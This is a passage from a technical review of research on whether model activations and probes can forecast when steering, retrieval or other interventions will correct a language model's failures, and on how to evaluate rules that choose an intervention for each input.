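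The repair rate is higher among triggered replies than overall because the system leaves untriggered replies alone. Their repair rate is zero, so including them lowers the average. If the trigger fires on 82.7% of the replies that contain an error, and 15.22% of those are repaired, the overall repair rate must be 0.827 × 15.22%, or 12.6%. The same factor connects the triggered and overall figures for both kinds of repair in both versions. The difference therefore doesn't support Ant Group's conclusion that the trigger selects replies with "greater correction potential", which would make the trigger a predictive marker.

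A trigger that fired on a random 82.7% of the errors would produce the same pattern. The rate of spoiled replies is also higher among triggered cases, but this doesn't show that the trigger selects replies that are especially easy to spoil.

By the same arithmetic, the trigger fired on about 83% of the replies with an error and 27% of the safe ones, so it does predict errors. It also avoids unnecessary damage. Leaving the intervention on all the time lowered the model's score on a mathematics competition from 66.7 to 60.0, but SingProbe-Med never fired on those problems, so the score stayed at 66.7. Ant Group doesn't report how many medical errors the always-on version repaired, so we can't tell whether the intervention works better on the replies that the trigger selects.

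### Choosing between continuations

A system can also use activations to choose among several pieces of text, without editing the activations. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* that steering often uses the wrong kind of direction. A standard steering vector comes from finished text that does or doesn't show a behaviour, so it captures signs that the behaviour has already occurred. They instead trained probes to predict the behaviour before it occurs.

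To create the training labels, they cut a model's replies off after each sentence, had the model complete each fragment ten times, and recorded the share of completions that showed the behaviour. They did this for six behaviours, including complying with harmful requests and siding with a user who is in the wrong. The resulting probes identified the more likely outcome 64% to 91% of the time. Ten completions give only a rough estimate of a probability, so errors in the labels may have lowered these scores. Probes trained only on final answers made much worse forecasts, although the difference shrank toward the end of the reasoning.

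The system steers by generating several candidates for the next sentence and keeping the one with the best forecast. On two models, this changed behaviour about as much as standard activation steering but with less loss of quality. On a third, gpt-oss-20b, it changed two behaviours that activation steering did not.

The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of forecasting, because the two methods differ in more than the probe. Selecting among sentences that the model wrote normally should preserve quality regardless of what the probe measures. Selection also requires the model to write several times as much text.

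Ant Group tested a similar approach on 16 partly written replies that could have become either safe or unsafe. It generated 24 short continuations of each and used SingProbe to score their risk. Discarding the half with the highest scores reduced the share of unsafe completions from about 76% to 53%. Discarding the half that actually proved riskiest gave almost the same result. If Ant Group ranked the continuations of all 16 replies together, as its description suggests, some of the gain may have come from dropping the riskiest replies altogether.

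In the arithmetic experiments, Goel and colleagues used the probe to choose among several versions of the next step. With Llama-3.1-8B, this corrected four wrong answers without making any correct ones wrong. The result is encouraging, but four cases are too few to show that the method is safe.

This kind of selection doesn't always require a probe. Liu generated ten answers to each medical question. Choosing one with a probe raised accuracy by 5.3 points, and choosing by majority vote raised it by 7.4 points. Many of the failures that steering couldn't fix could therefore be corrected, using about ten times as much compute.

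### Do activations show which failures are correctable?

These studies mostly measure how many failures an intervention corrects, not whether anyone could have predicted which ones it would correct. Basu and colleagues' separator vector corrected 19 missed hazards and left 60 uncorrected, but they didn't test whether the two groups had different activations before steering. An intervention with a low average correction rate could still reliably fix a particular group of failures.

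In one direct test, Liu found no correlation between the probe's confidence and the effect of steering on individual questions (r = −0.002). However, the main experiments ran each question only once with steering and once without. If the correlation used the same data, much of the measured effect on each question was due to chance, which would hide any relationship that wasn't strong.

Another of Liu's results is more promising, although Liu doesn't present it as a test of correctability. A majority vote over ten attempts corrects every overthinking error, because an error counts as overthinking only if most attempts are right, but it corrected only 19% of the other errors. A probe that separates overthinking from other errors therefore also indicates which failures a majority vote will fix. Liu's probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.67, but only from the activations at the end of a finished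 answer.

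## Can activations forecast whether an intervention will succeed?

Activations can forecast whether steering will succeed, but the strongest results either score a whole concept, so every input gets the same score, or rely on activations read after steering has begun. A selection rule needs to forecast success on a single input from activations read beforehand, and there is much less evidence that this is possible. A concept-level score can help a developer decide whether to include a vector among the options, but a deployed system can't use it to decide which requests to steer.

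### Forecasts for a whole concept

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes work by Tan and colleagues (2024), who found that steering vectors with a useful average effect often did nothing on some inputs and pushed others the wrong way. Tan and colleagues also found some behaviours that they could not steer at all. The share of inputs pushed the wrong way is therefore worth reporting alongside the average effect.

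Braun looked for properties of the training data that distinguish behaviours that steer reliably from those that don't, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each question has one answer that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, and the steering vector is the average difference in activations between them. Steering was more reliable when the differences for individual questions pointed in similar directions. It was also more reliable when the two kinds of answer were well separated along the steering vector. To measure separation, Braun projects each activation onto the vector, which reduces it to a single number, and calculates:

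d′ = |mean with the behaviour − mean without it| / √(average of the two variances)

Suppose the two means are 2 units apart. If each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. If the standard deviation is 2, d′ is 1 and the AUROC is only 0.76, assuming bell-shaped distributions.

Braun suggests that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. Rewriting the training prompts didn't solve the problem. Seven prompt types produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well and tended to succeed on the same behaviours.

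*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) tested similar measures on six models and 38 datasets, seven of them about safety. It defined steerability as how quickly the model's average preference for the desired answer rises as steering gets stronger. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two groups of activations. Its correlation with steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across the models.

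A longer vector has a higher signal-to-noise ratio and also changes activations more at any given strength, so vector length could explain part of this correlation. But a measure of directional agreement that ignores length correlated almost as strongly, at 0.63 to 0.82. Bhattarai and Alhanai also built artificial activations with a known concept direction, and the signal-to-noise ratio closely tracked how well the steering vector matched that direction (a rank correlation of 0.91). The ratio therefore seems to measure the quality of the vector, which is the same for every input.

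### A concept can be easy to detect and hard to steer

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses a measure called linear accessibility. A model's last step turns the final activations into a score for every possible next token. Billa applies that step to an earlier layer's activations and counts how often the top-scoring token is the right answer. The measure requires no training.

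Across 24 concepts, each with two possible answers, a concept's highest accessibility at any layer correlated with the largest effect of steering, measured as the change in a target token's probability. The rank correlation was 0.86 to 0.91, depending on the model. For example, "continent" had an accessibility of 0.70, and steering raised the target token's probability by 77 percentage points on Llama-8B.

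Part of the correlation comes from concepts with almost no accessibility and almost no response to steering. Without them, the correlation fell to about 0.5 on two of the smaller models but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 on three others. The forecast also worked only for closely matched concepts. Among concepts that differed in number of answers and prompt style, the correlation was 0.18, indistinguishable from zero.

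In one of the failures, gender had an accessibility of 0.50, but steering toward "she" raised the word's probability by only 1.2 points. Billa attributes the small gain to limited room for improvement, since the probability started at about 40%. That explanation seems incomplete, because the probability could still have risen by about 60 points.

Billa also trained ordinary probes on the same model. They classified the answers with over 93% accuracy at every layer, yet steering at the early layers had no effect. Probe accuracy was a similarly poor guide to whether steering would help in the failed corrections of medical and trivia answers. Linear accessibility did better because it measures whether the concept lines up with the directions that the model converts into words. So far it applies only to one-token answers, and most safety failures involve much longer replies.

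### Forecasts for an internal feature

A developer can also steer a model by pushing its activations along the direction of a feature found by a sparse autoencoder. Features differ in how large a push they need. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast the size of the push from the autoencoder's weights, without running the model. For each feature, they measured the smallest push that raised refusals by 10 percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts.

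Features whose directions lay close to those of many others tended to need a weaker push. The rank correlation was −0.55 in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, −0.29 at the same layer of a 2-billion-parameter version, and between −0.16 and −0.27 in a Llama model. The weights could be used to partly rank features by the strength they required, but hardly to predict the strength itself. The refusal detector missed more than 40% of refusals, which probably added noise to these results.

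Khan and colleagues suggest that steering along a crowded direction also activates neighbouring features, some of which promote refusal too. If so, the features that are easiest to steer might also have the most side effects. They left side effects for later work, so it isn't clear whether an easily steered feature is a good choice for a safety intervention. Like the measures for concepts, the score is the same for every request.

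### Reading the first tokens of a steered reply

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* forecasts whether steering will succeed on individual inputs. It introduces ASTEER, a dataset of 1.4 million steered replies, and SteerBoost, a classifier that makes this prediction from the first six tokens of a steered reply.

The dataset combines 150 concepts with 50 prompts. The researchers built steering vectors in two ways and tested 45 strengths for one and 18 for the other, on three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. A language model then assigned each reply to one of three outcomes:

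- under-steered, if the reply made sense but lacked the concept;
- successful, if it had the concept and still answered the prompt;
- over-steered, if it no longer answered the prompt coherently.

The labels agreed well with human judgements on a sample of 600 replies (kappa of 0.83). Only 11% to 23% of replies were successful, depending on the model and the type of vector. The success rate rose and then fell as strength increased. The best range of strengths varied a lot between concepts and somewhat less between prompts.

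To make a forecast, SteerBoost follows these steps:

1. Generate six tokens with steering on, and save the activations.
2. Run the unsteered model on the same prompt and the same six tokens.
3. Compare the two sets of activations at four token positions and seven layers.
4. Give the comparisons, the strength and the length of the steering vector to a classifier made of many small decision trees.

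Because both runs process identical text, any difference between their activations comes from the steering. One of the most useful comparisons was:

alignment = cosine of the angle between (h_steered − h_unsteered) and v

Here h is an activation vector and v is the steering vector. An alignment of 1 means the activations moved exactly in the intended direction, and 0 means they moved at right angles to it. At the steered layer, steering moves the activations along v, but later layers can change the direction of that shift. The direction of the shift was more informative than its size. The first two tokens accounted for over three quarters of the classifier's measured reliance on the comparisons.

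The researchers tested the classifier on 30 concepts kept out of training and on new prompts for the 120 concepts used in training. They measured performance with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes, which ranges from 0 to 1. With vectors made from average differences, the classifier scored about 0.80 on familiar concepts and 0.70 on new ones. With vectors taken from a trained probe, it scored 0.68 to 0.74 on familiar concepts and 0.65 to 0.69 on new ones.

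The classifier was least accurate on successful replies. It correctly identified 87% to 93% of over-steered replies, but misclassified 20% to 37% of successful replies as under-steered.

### How much of the forecast concerns the input?

A forecaster could get many of these cases right without looking at the input, because weak pushes usually under-steer and strong ones usually over-steer. The researchers trained a version of SteerBoost that saw only the strength and the length of the vector. The table gives its macro-F1 for vectors made from average differences:

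| Model | Familiar concepts, full version | Familiar concepts, strength and length only | New concepts, full version | New concepts, strength and length only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

The activations clearly helped with new concepts but added almost nothing on familiar concepts with Llama. Even the larger gains don't show that SteerBoost can distinguish between inputs. A deployer would normally use a fixed vector and strength and want to know which requests they will work on. The scores in the table pool all strengths and concepts, so a classifier could achieve them by learning which strengths suit which vectors. A more relevant test would hold the vector and strength constant and calculate the AUROC across prompts. With only 50 prompts in the whole dataset, it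 would be imprecise for any one concept.

The outcome also differs from what a safety system needs to predict. Most of the 150 concepts concern style, format or topic, such as using emojis, writing in rhyming couplets or mentioning cooking. A few are more relevant to safety, such as including an explicit warning, but the prompts are ordinary instructions. A reply counts as successful if it shows the concept and makes sense, whether or not anything was wrong with the unsteered reply. The labels therefore don't measure recovery or disruption rates.

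### Using the forecast to find a strength

To find a strength that works on a given prompt, SteerBoost scores all 45 strengths from six tokens each and ranks them. The system then generates full replies at up to 20 of the top-ranked strengths, in order, and a judge model checks each reply, stopping at the first success.

SteerBoost's search succeeded on about 98% of the cases in which any of the 45 strengths worked, while generating about 11% as many tokens as an exhaustive search. It needed about 40% as many tokens as the simpler method of trying the strengths from weakest to strongest and stopping at the first success.

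The 98% figure reflects the whole search more than the forecast. SteerBoost could be wrong 19 times and still count as successful on the 20th attempt, because the judge rejected the failures. The search also beat reusing the strength that had worked best for the same concept in training, but that method had only one attempt. The success rate of SteerBoost's first choice would be more useful for choosing an intervention without a judge.

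SteerBoost's score is a response marker, which is less of a drawback here than in medicine because a system can discard the six steered tokens and start again from the prompt before the user sees anything. The system can therefore use a short trial to decide whether to steer the final reply. Each trial adds a small delay, and the system would have to run one for each vector or strength it was considering.

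AdaSteer needs no trial, because it predicts the required strength from activations read before steering. That makes its forecast closer to a predictive marker.

### Testing a small dose first

Another kind of trial is to apply a very weak push and measure how the model responds. In *Predictive Memory Localization*, Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared this with forecasts from activations alone. They built separate steering directions for each of 3,000 questions about facts and reasoning. For one chemistry question, for example, the directions came from statements that gave the correct answer, 72.0 seconds, and statements that gave 56.6 seconds instead.

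They measured the model's preference between the right and wrong answers:

margin = log(probability of right answer) − log(probability of wrong answer)

Then they pushed the activations both ways along each direction and recorded whether the margin moved as intended. They also checked whether this damaged the model's answers to related questions and to general ones, such as a question about Newton's laws of motion. They counted an effect only if it was larger than 95% of the effects of random directions.

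The small dose had a strength of 0.1, and the task was to forecast what would happen at 0.25 and 0.5. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over eight outcomes that covered both intended effects and damage:

| Information used for the forecast | New questions | New datasets | New subject areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margins without steering, plus background data | 0.686 | 0.645 | 0.642 |
| The same, plus static signals from activations | 0.688 | 0.644 | 0.641 |
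| Margins and background data, plus the response to a small dose | 0.848 | 0.841 | 0.838 |

The static signals included how well the direction separated right statements from wrong ones. They added almost nothing here and only 1 to 2 points in two other models, while the small dose added 16 points or more in every model. This is evidence against using these particular summaries of the activations, but a probe trained directly on many activation vectors labelled with the measured effect of steering might still work.

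The response to the small dose may partly have reflected fragility, meaning that any push would change the model's preference on that question. At one layer, the best type of direction had a large enough intended effect in 13.1% of cases, but random directions did in 9.5%. Comparing the response to the small dose with the response to an equally small sham dose would help to settle this.

Jing and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose a strength for each case, or to leave the model alone. They scored each choice by how far the margin moved in the intended direction, minus any damage to the other answers. On 100 new questions, the average scores were:

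| Policy | Making the right answer less likely | Making it more likely |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed strength chosen on training data | −0.041 | −0.026 |
| Strength chosen without a small dose | −0.018 | −0.017 |
| Strength chosen after a small dose | +0.013 | +0.008 |
| Best strength in hindsight | +0.084 | +0.089 |

Choosing the strength after a small dose, rather than using a fixed strength, cut the rate of damage to related answers from 6.0% to 1.8% in one direction and from 5.2% to 2.2% in the other. Much of this reduction came from not intervening at all, which happened in 39% to 45% of cases. The fixed strength did more harm than good, so no intervention is the fairer baseline. The advantage over that baseline was small, and it was not statistically significant when the aim was to make the right answer more likely.

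This method would be difficult to apply to live factual questions because both the directions and the margin require knowing the right answer. Refusals might be easier, since a system could measure how a weak push changes the probability of common refusal openings without knowing the correct reply. Larger margins didn't reliably turn wrong answers into right ones when the model wrote freely. The response to steering also only weakly predicted the results of ROME, a method that permanently changes a fact by editing the model's weights.

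### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

In *Would this change your answer?*, a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether activations help predict the effect of changing the prompt, which is closer to adding a safety instruction than steering is. Their system, CHIVE, finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and tests possible causes by paired replay. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 replies. After the investigating model renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30.

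The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would substantially change how often a behaviour occurred. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it had changed it by 15 or less. Another model then read the conversation, including Gemma's reply, and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs, it could also use one of three tools for reading Gemma's activations:

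- an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations;
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words;
- a sparse autoencoder, which lists the active features and a short description of each.

The table gives the AUROC on 1,294 claims:

| Model making the forecast | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
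|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved the forecasts, and two of them made Gemini's much worse. The results were similar when the researchers studied a different target model, allowed more tool calls or had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts overnight.

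The tools did affect Opus's forecasts. The natural-language autoencoder changed its verdict on 10% to 16% of claims, usually toward predicting that the edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the loss and gain roughly cancelled out.

The descriptions usually mentioned the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. In a sample of 479 true claims, only three came with a description stating explicitly that the edited feature caused the behaviour. The conversation already contained most of the other clues. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools should "only be treated as suggestive evidence", although Anthropic uses similar tools in its safety evaluations.

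Activations may still contain information about the effect of an edit despite this result. The tools produce general descriptions, and nobody had trained them to predict these effects. A probe trained on the measured outcomes might do better. Karvonen and colleagues let the tools read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment that the model was supposed to predict. That rule excluded small doses, the most informative signal in Jing and colleagues' study. Most of the behaviours were fairly simple, such as coding mistakes, and the edits were tests of possible causes rather than safety measures.

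Another experiment suggests that activation-based forecasts could struggle to beat text-based ones. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict how edits would change its own behaviour, and trained a Llama model on the same data about Qwen. If Qwen could use helpful information in its own activations that was missing from the text, it should have made better forecasts than Llama. It didn't, and the result was the same when they swapped the models' roles.

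The training data for these forecasts was fairly cheap to collect. The researchers completed 28,330 investigations for about $26,000, plus the cost of running Qwen. Each investigation included roughly five to eight edits, with ten replies per edit. Developers could collect labels for safety interventions in much the same way, by replacing the edits with cautionary instructions, retrieved passages or steering vectors and having a judge check the replies.

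## Can a signal pick the best of several interventions for one input?

A signal can sometimes show whether an input needs an intervention, but there is little evidence so far that it can pick the best of several. In the best-controlled studies, choosing an intervention for each input usually did no better than applying one well-chosen intervention to every input. Steering vectors tailored to each input have had more success, though often only in comparison with weak alternatives. Most of this research measures task accuracy, and only some of the steering studies measure safety.

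### The value of a selection rule

A selection rule is worth using only if it beats the best fixed intervention:

value = average outcome with the rule − average outcome with the best fixed intervention − extra costs

In the earlier example of requests A, B and C, steering only the requests likely to fail is worth 2 percentage points before costs, and choosing the right option for each request is worth 15.

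The developer should choose the rule and the fixed intervention on one set of inputs and score them on another. Researchers who build programs that pick a solver for each mathematical problem have long done this. In *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (2018), the baseline is the "single best solver", the one that does best on the training problems, and the time spent computing the signal counts against the rule.

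Weaker baselines can make a rule look good even if it ignores the input. Suppose three interventions succeed on 80%, 60% and 40% of attempts, whatever the input. A rule that always picks the first beats the average of the other two by 30 percentage points.

### Why perfect hindsight looks too good

Researchers often estimate the most that any selection rule could achieve by running every intervention on each input and keeping the best result. This method is called an oracle, or a "virtual best solver". *Partition Scores Are Not System Scores* (2026) found that oracle-style scores are a standard point of comparison in four areas of research on choosing algorithms.

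Chance inflates these oracle scores. Suppose three interventions each succeed independently 70% of the time on every input. At least one of them will succeed in 1 − 0.3³, or 97%, of cases. The oracle therefore scores 27 points higher than any single intervention, but no signal could achieve any of that gain, because the three interventions are equally good for every input. Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation*, identified this bias in oracles that use one run per solver and argued that it helps explain why real selection rules seem to fall so far short of the oracle.

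A simple correction is to choose the intervention on one run and score it on another. In the example this gives 70%, the right answer. But the corrected score is too low when the interventions do differ. Suppose each of two interventions succeeds 90% of the time on its own half of the inputs and 50% on the other half. A perfect rule would succeed 90% of the time. The uncorrected oracle gives 95%, while choosing on one run and scoring on another gives only 78%, because one run is often not enough to identify the better intervention. The true ceiling lies between the two estimates, and the gap between them shrinks with more runs.

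### Matching fixes to an agent's failures

*Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* includes 718,848 runs across nine benchmarks, four models, four options for written instructions (including none), four levels of supporting software and three computing budgets. The configurations ran on the same tasks, so the researchers could look up what another intervention would have done for any failure.

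The table shows how often each option succeeded on tasks that a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, had failed. "Error feedback" means supporting software that reports errors to the model and allows up to three retries.

| Type of failure | Same again | Written instructions | Error feedback | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a procedure (53 failures) | 9.4% | 20.8% | 9.4% | 37.7% |
| Execution, including wrong answer format (428) | 4.3% | 18.4% | 33.5% | 48.2% |
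| Missing knowledge or declining to answer (267) | 0.4% | 1.5% | 0.4% | 65.5% |

Error feedback's 9.6-point advantage on execution failures, mentioned earlier, is over the average result of three alternatives, which were instructions, a larger budget and a stronger model. Error feedback beat the best alternative that kept the same model by 15 points, but it lost to the stronger model by about 15 points.

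The stronger model did best on all three types of failure, so knowing the type would change the choice only if the stronger model's cost mattered. The better option between instructions and error feedback seems to depend on the type, but instructions fixed only 11 of the 53 procedural failures and error feedback fixed 5, which is too few to be confident. The procedural failures also came from a single benchmark, as did the knowledge failures, so knowing the type may add little to knowing which benchmark a task belongs to. In two benchmarks that contained several types, adding the type improved predictions of which intervention would help on some measures, but not on AUROC.

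The researchers then tried to choose a configuration for each task from its text:

| Policy | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| One fixed configuration | 45.3% |
| Choose from the task's text | 39.4% |
| Predict the type of failure, then choose | 40.1% |
| Oracle, chosen and scored on the same runs | 58.1% |
| Oracle, chosen on one run and scored on the other two | 49.2% |

Both rules did worse than the fixed configuration. The test was hard because the rules had to work on benchmark families that were not in their training data. The two oracle scores suggest that a perfect rule would gain between 4 and 13 points.

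Waiting for a first attempt didn't help much either. A classifier that used the records of earlier attempts predicted, with an AUROC of 0.945, which failures error feedback would fix. That figure is optimistic, because the classifier had access to repeated attempts at the same task. But even a perfect forecast would have added little, because error feedback seldom did harm. Using it on every task gave a success rate of 41.6%, and using it only where it helped would have given 43.1%. Using it only after a failed first attempt reached 42.1%, but this took 68% more tokens and required knowing which attempts had failed.

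Most failures gave no visible sign. The researchers tested a rule that passed a task to a stronger model when the small model's run ended in, for example, an error message or a refusal to answer. The small model had failed in 98% to 100% of the cases the rule passed on, but the rule caught only 11% of all failures. The stronger model was also less likely to fix the failures that the rule caught (22% to 23%) than those it missed (32% to 45%).

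Choosing a model once for each benchmark worked better. The researchers ran the small model and a stronger one, GPT-5.6-sol, on 20 labelled tasks, then used the stronger model for the whole benchmark only if it scored higher. This gave an average score of 57.4, compared with 53.5 for always using GPT-5.6-sol, and cost 36% less, excluding the cost of labelling.

Some of that gain may come from problems with answer format. One set of instructions, written for the small model, cut GPT-5.6-sol's accuracy on a reading benchmark from 62.0% to 13.6%, even though 74.1% of its responses still contained the correct answer. A deployer who fixed the format first might gain less from choosing between the models.

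### Deciding when to retrieve documents

The signals in that study came from logs and task text. A model's own confidence might be more informative. Retrieval is a good test of this because a document can supply a fact the model lacks or lead the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, had Qwen3 models answer questions without documents and used the probability of each answer to measure confidence. Depending on that score, the system kept the answer or tried again with one or five retrieved passages. The researchers compared this with fixed policies with the same limit on the average number of passages, including random mixtures such as retrieving one passage for a random half of the questions.

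The table gives results for trivia questions. The last column shows the gain over the best fixed policy when the system could read an average of up to three passages per question.

| Model and source | Accuracy, no passages | Accuracy, five passages | Recovery rate | Disruption rate | Gain from choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, prepared passages | 54.1% | 84.1% | 73% | 7% | 0.8 points |
| 8B, Wikipedia | 54.1% | 55.5% | 32% | 24% | 4.8 points |
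| 32B, Wikipedia | 68.2% | 61.6% | 29% | 23% | 1.0 point |

The disruption–recovery threshold helps explain the pattern. With prepared passages, the threshold is about 8%, so retrieval is worthwhile for almost every question. With Wikipedia, the 8B model's threshold is 43% and its average failure rate is 46%, so many questions fall on each side of the threshold. The 32B model has a similar threshold but fails only 32% of the time, so the best fixed policy is close to never retrieving.

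Confidence helped decide whether to retrieve anything, but not how much. Using it to identify questions that needed five passages instead of one worked little better than chance. The result also depended on which fixed policies the researchers included in the comparison. With prepared passages, a fixed policy of reading two or three for every question beat the adaptive system by 1.3 points on the trivia questions and 2.1 points on a set of real search queries.

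Choosing separately for each question was more useful when retrieval was scarce. With a limit of half a passage per question, the adaptive system beat the best fixed policy in all seven settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 points. Human review is also scarce, since reviewers can check only a small share of conversations.

Computing the signal was slow, because generating the first answer took nearly as long as generating an answer with one passage. After Dong and colleagues counted that time, gains remained only in some Wikipedia settings where the system skipped retrieval for most questions. Some other systems base the decision on activations, also called hidden states. A probe that used activations from the prompt, before the model began to answer, would avoid most of the delay, but it would be useful only if it ranked questions about as well as confidence does.

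Such a probe would also need to provide useful information that the text of the question does not. *Beyond the Query* (2026) describes a suitable comparison for signals from an initial search. It trains two rules that are identical except that one gets only the question and the other also gets the search results. Replacing the search results with activations would test a probe in the same way.

Another approach is to let the model decide whether to retrieve documents. *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found that accuracy on mathematics problems was highest when the model chose not to retrieve, and presented this as evidence that the model can assess gaps in its own knowledge. That may be right, but it makes the choice a prognostic marker, which predicts accuracy rather than the benefit of retrieval. A model that skips retrieval on easy problems will do well on them whether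 or not retrieval helps with the others. On one set of school mathematics problems, the model retrieved documents for only 7%, and overall accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.2%.

### Choosing a repair for failed reasoning

Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026), in *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, looked for signals in the probabilities a model assigns to each token. They studied small models that had already failed a problem in mathematics, science or code, and compared five repairs. One was simply to try again. Another made the choice of words more random at a point where the reasoning seemed to go wrong. The other three mixed in the predictions of the original model from before it received extra training in reasoning:

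mixed score = 0.7 × trained model's score + 0.3 × original model's score

The system applied this formula to every possible next token, at the suspected trouble spot, at a random position, or throughout the answer. Mixing can change which token is most likely, so it might fix errors that the model makes consistently, whereas trying again only draws another sample from the same probabilities.

The rule for choosing a repair used three features of the failed attempts:

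- If the two models disagreed throughout the answer, the rule mixed their scores everywhere.
- If the disagreement was concentrated in one place, it mixed them there.
- If extra randomness could greatly change the prediction at the worst point, it added randomness there.

Whichever feature was most unusual determined the repair, so the rule needed no training on the results of repairs. The table gives success rates on all failed problems and on a subset that the researchers call "Steerable-Hard":

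| Policy | All 1,423 failures | 528 Steerable-Hard failures | Compute, relative to one retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always try again | 37.2% | 16.3% | 1 |
| Rule based on the three features | 37.3% | 28.5% | 1.4 |
| Classifier trained on measured results | 37.4% | 30.2% | 66.5 |
| Best repair for each model and set of problems | 39.0% | 32.1% | 66.5 |
| Oracle for each problem | 51.4% | 46.8% | 66.5 |

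Across all failures, the rule did no better than trying again and used 40% more compute. It gained 12.2 points on the Steerable-Hard subset, which the paper emphasises, but lost 7.2 points on the remaining failures. A problem belongs to the subset if trying again fails at least half the time and another repair succeeds at least 5 points more often. A deployed system could identify these problems only by trying the repairs.

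Selecting problems in this way can also create a gain by chance. Suppose all five repairs succeed on 40% of attempts at every problem, and researchers try each repair three times. Among problems that meet the two conditions, trying again would succeed on average 21% of the time, and the other repairs 42%. On the remaining problems, trying again would do better than the other repairs. The observed gain of 12.2 points therefore doesn't establish that the features picked the right repair.

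The main comparison also leaves out the best fixed repair. In a separate analysis, Islah and colleagues sorted the failures into groups and gave each group the repair that had worked best for it. This fixed 891 problems, compared with 879 for always mixing at a random position and 860 for trying again. The gain of 12 problems is probably too high, because they chose the repairs using the same results they used to measure the gain.

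The groups were more useful for predicting whether a failure was fixable than for choosing a repair. In the seven groups with published results, the success rate for trying again ranged from 40% to 91%, while the advantage of mixing at a random position over trying again ranged only from −3 to +4 percentage points. The researchers could not predict the best repair for an individual problem better than a simple baseline did.

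### Telling types of failure apart from activations

A probe might be able to identify the cause of a failure, and so suggest a repair. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested this on two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They took wrong answers to hard mathematics problems, restarted the model from many points in its reasoning, and recorded how often it went on to reach the right answer. This gave three types of failure:

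- **Capability gap:** the model almost never succeeds, even from the beginning.
- **Derailment:** the model could have succeeded until a particular step, but almost never does afterwards.
- **Near miss:** the model could still succeed from every point the researchers checked.

These types suggest different repairs. A capability gap might need a stronger model, a derailment might need a return to an earlier step, and a near miss might need only a new ending. The researchers didn't test any repairs.

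A standard probe trained on whether the final answer was right did not reliably identify the failure types. On the 8B model, it rated 81% of derailments and 47% of near misses as more likely right than wrong. A second probe used the same activations but was trained on how often the restarted attempts succeeded, and it ranked the two types in the opposite order. The AUROC for scoring a derailment above a near miss was 0.76 with the first probe and 0.40 with the second. A developer therefore can't assume that a low score from a failure probe indicates a particular type of failure.

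Another classifier used activations from a finished wrong answer to separate capability gaps from derailments. It beat the best method without activations by 0.055 AUROC on the 8B model and 0.049 on the 4B model, so only the 8B result reached the 0.05 advantage that the researchers had decided in advance would be meaningful. Finding the step where the reasoning derailed was harder. In ten comparisons on the 4B model, a probe trained to find that step never beat a rule that always guessed the same fraction of the way through the answer. Averaging several probes beat the rule in one of two versions.

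A more promising probe, also trained on the restarted attempts, separated near misses from derailments with an AUROC of 0.91. Subhnil and colleagues attach little importance to this result, since the restarts near the end of the answer also define the difference between the two types. But that overlap is an advantage for choosing an intervention. Restarting near the end is itself a repair, so the probe was trained on the measured results of an intervention rather than on failures alone. It might help a system decide whether to rewrite the ending or go back further. It remains to be tested whether a method that doesn't use activations could do equally well.

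### Steering vectors tailored to each input

AdaSteer and SteerBoost adapt the strength of steering to the input, while other methods adapt the direction of steering. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts activations from good and bad examples into two to six clusters each, then pairs the clusters to make several steering vectors. In one version, the system picks the vector most closely aligned with the current activation.

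They tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by refusing to answer. The nearest fixed equivalent is ITI, which steers with one direction per attention head. The "best fixed method" column takes the highest score among four methods that treat every input alike:

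| Model | No steering | ITI | Best fixed method | IDEEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 56.7 | 50.9 | 87.3 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6 | 75.2 | 83.5 | 79.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.7 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 79.8 |
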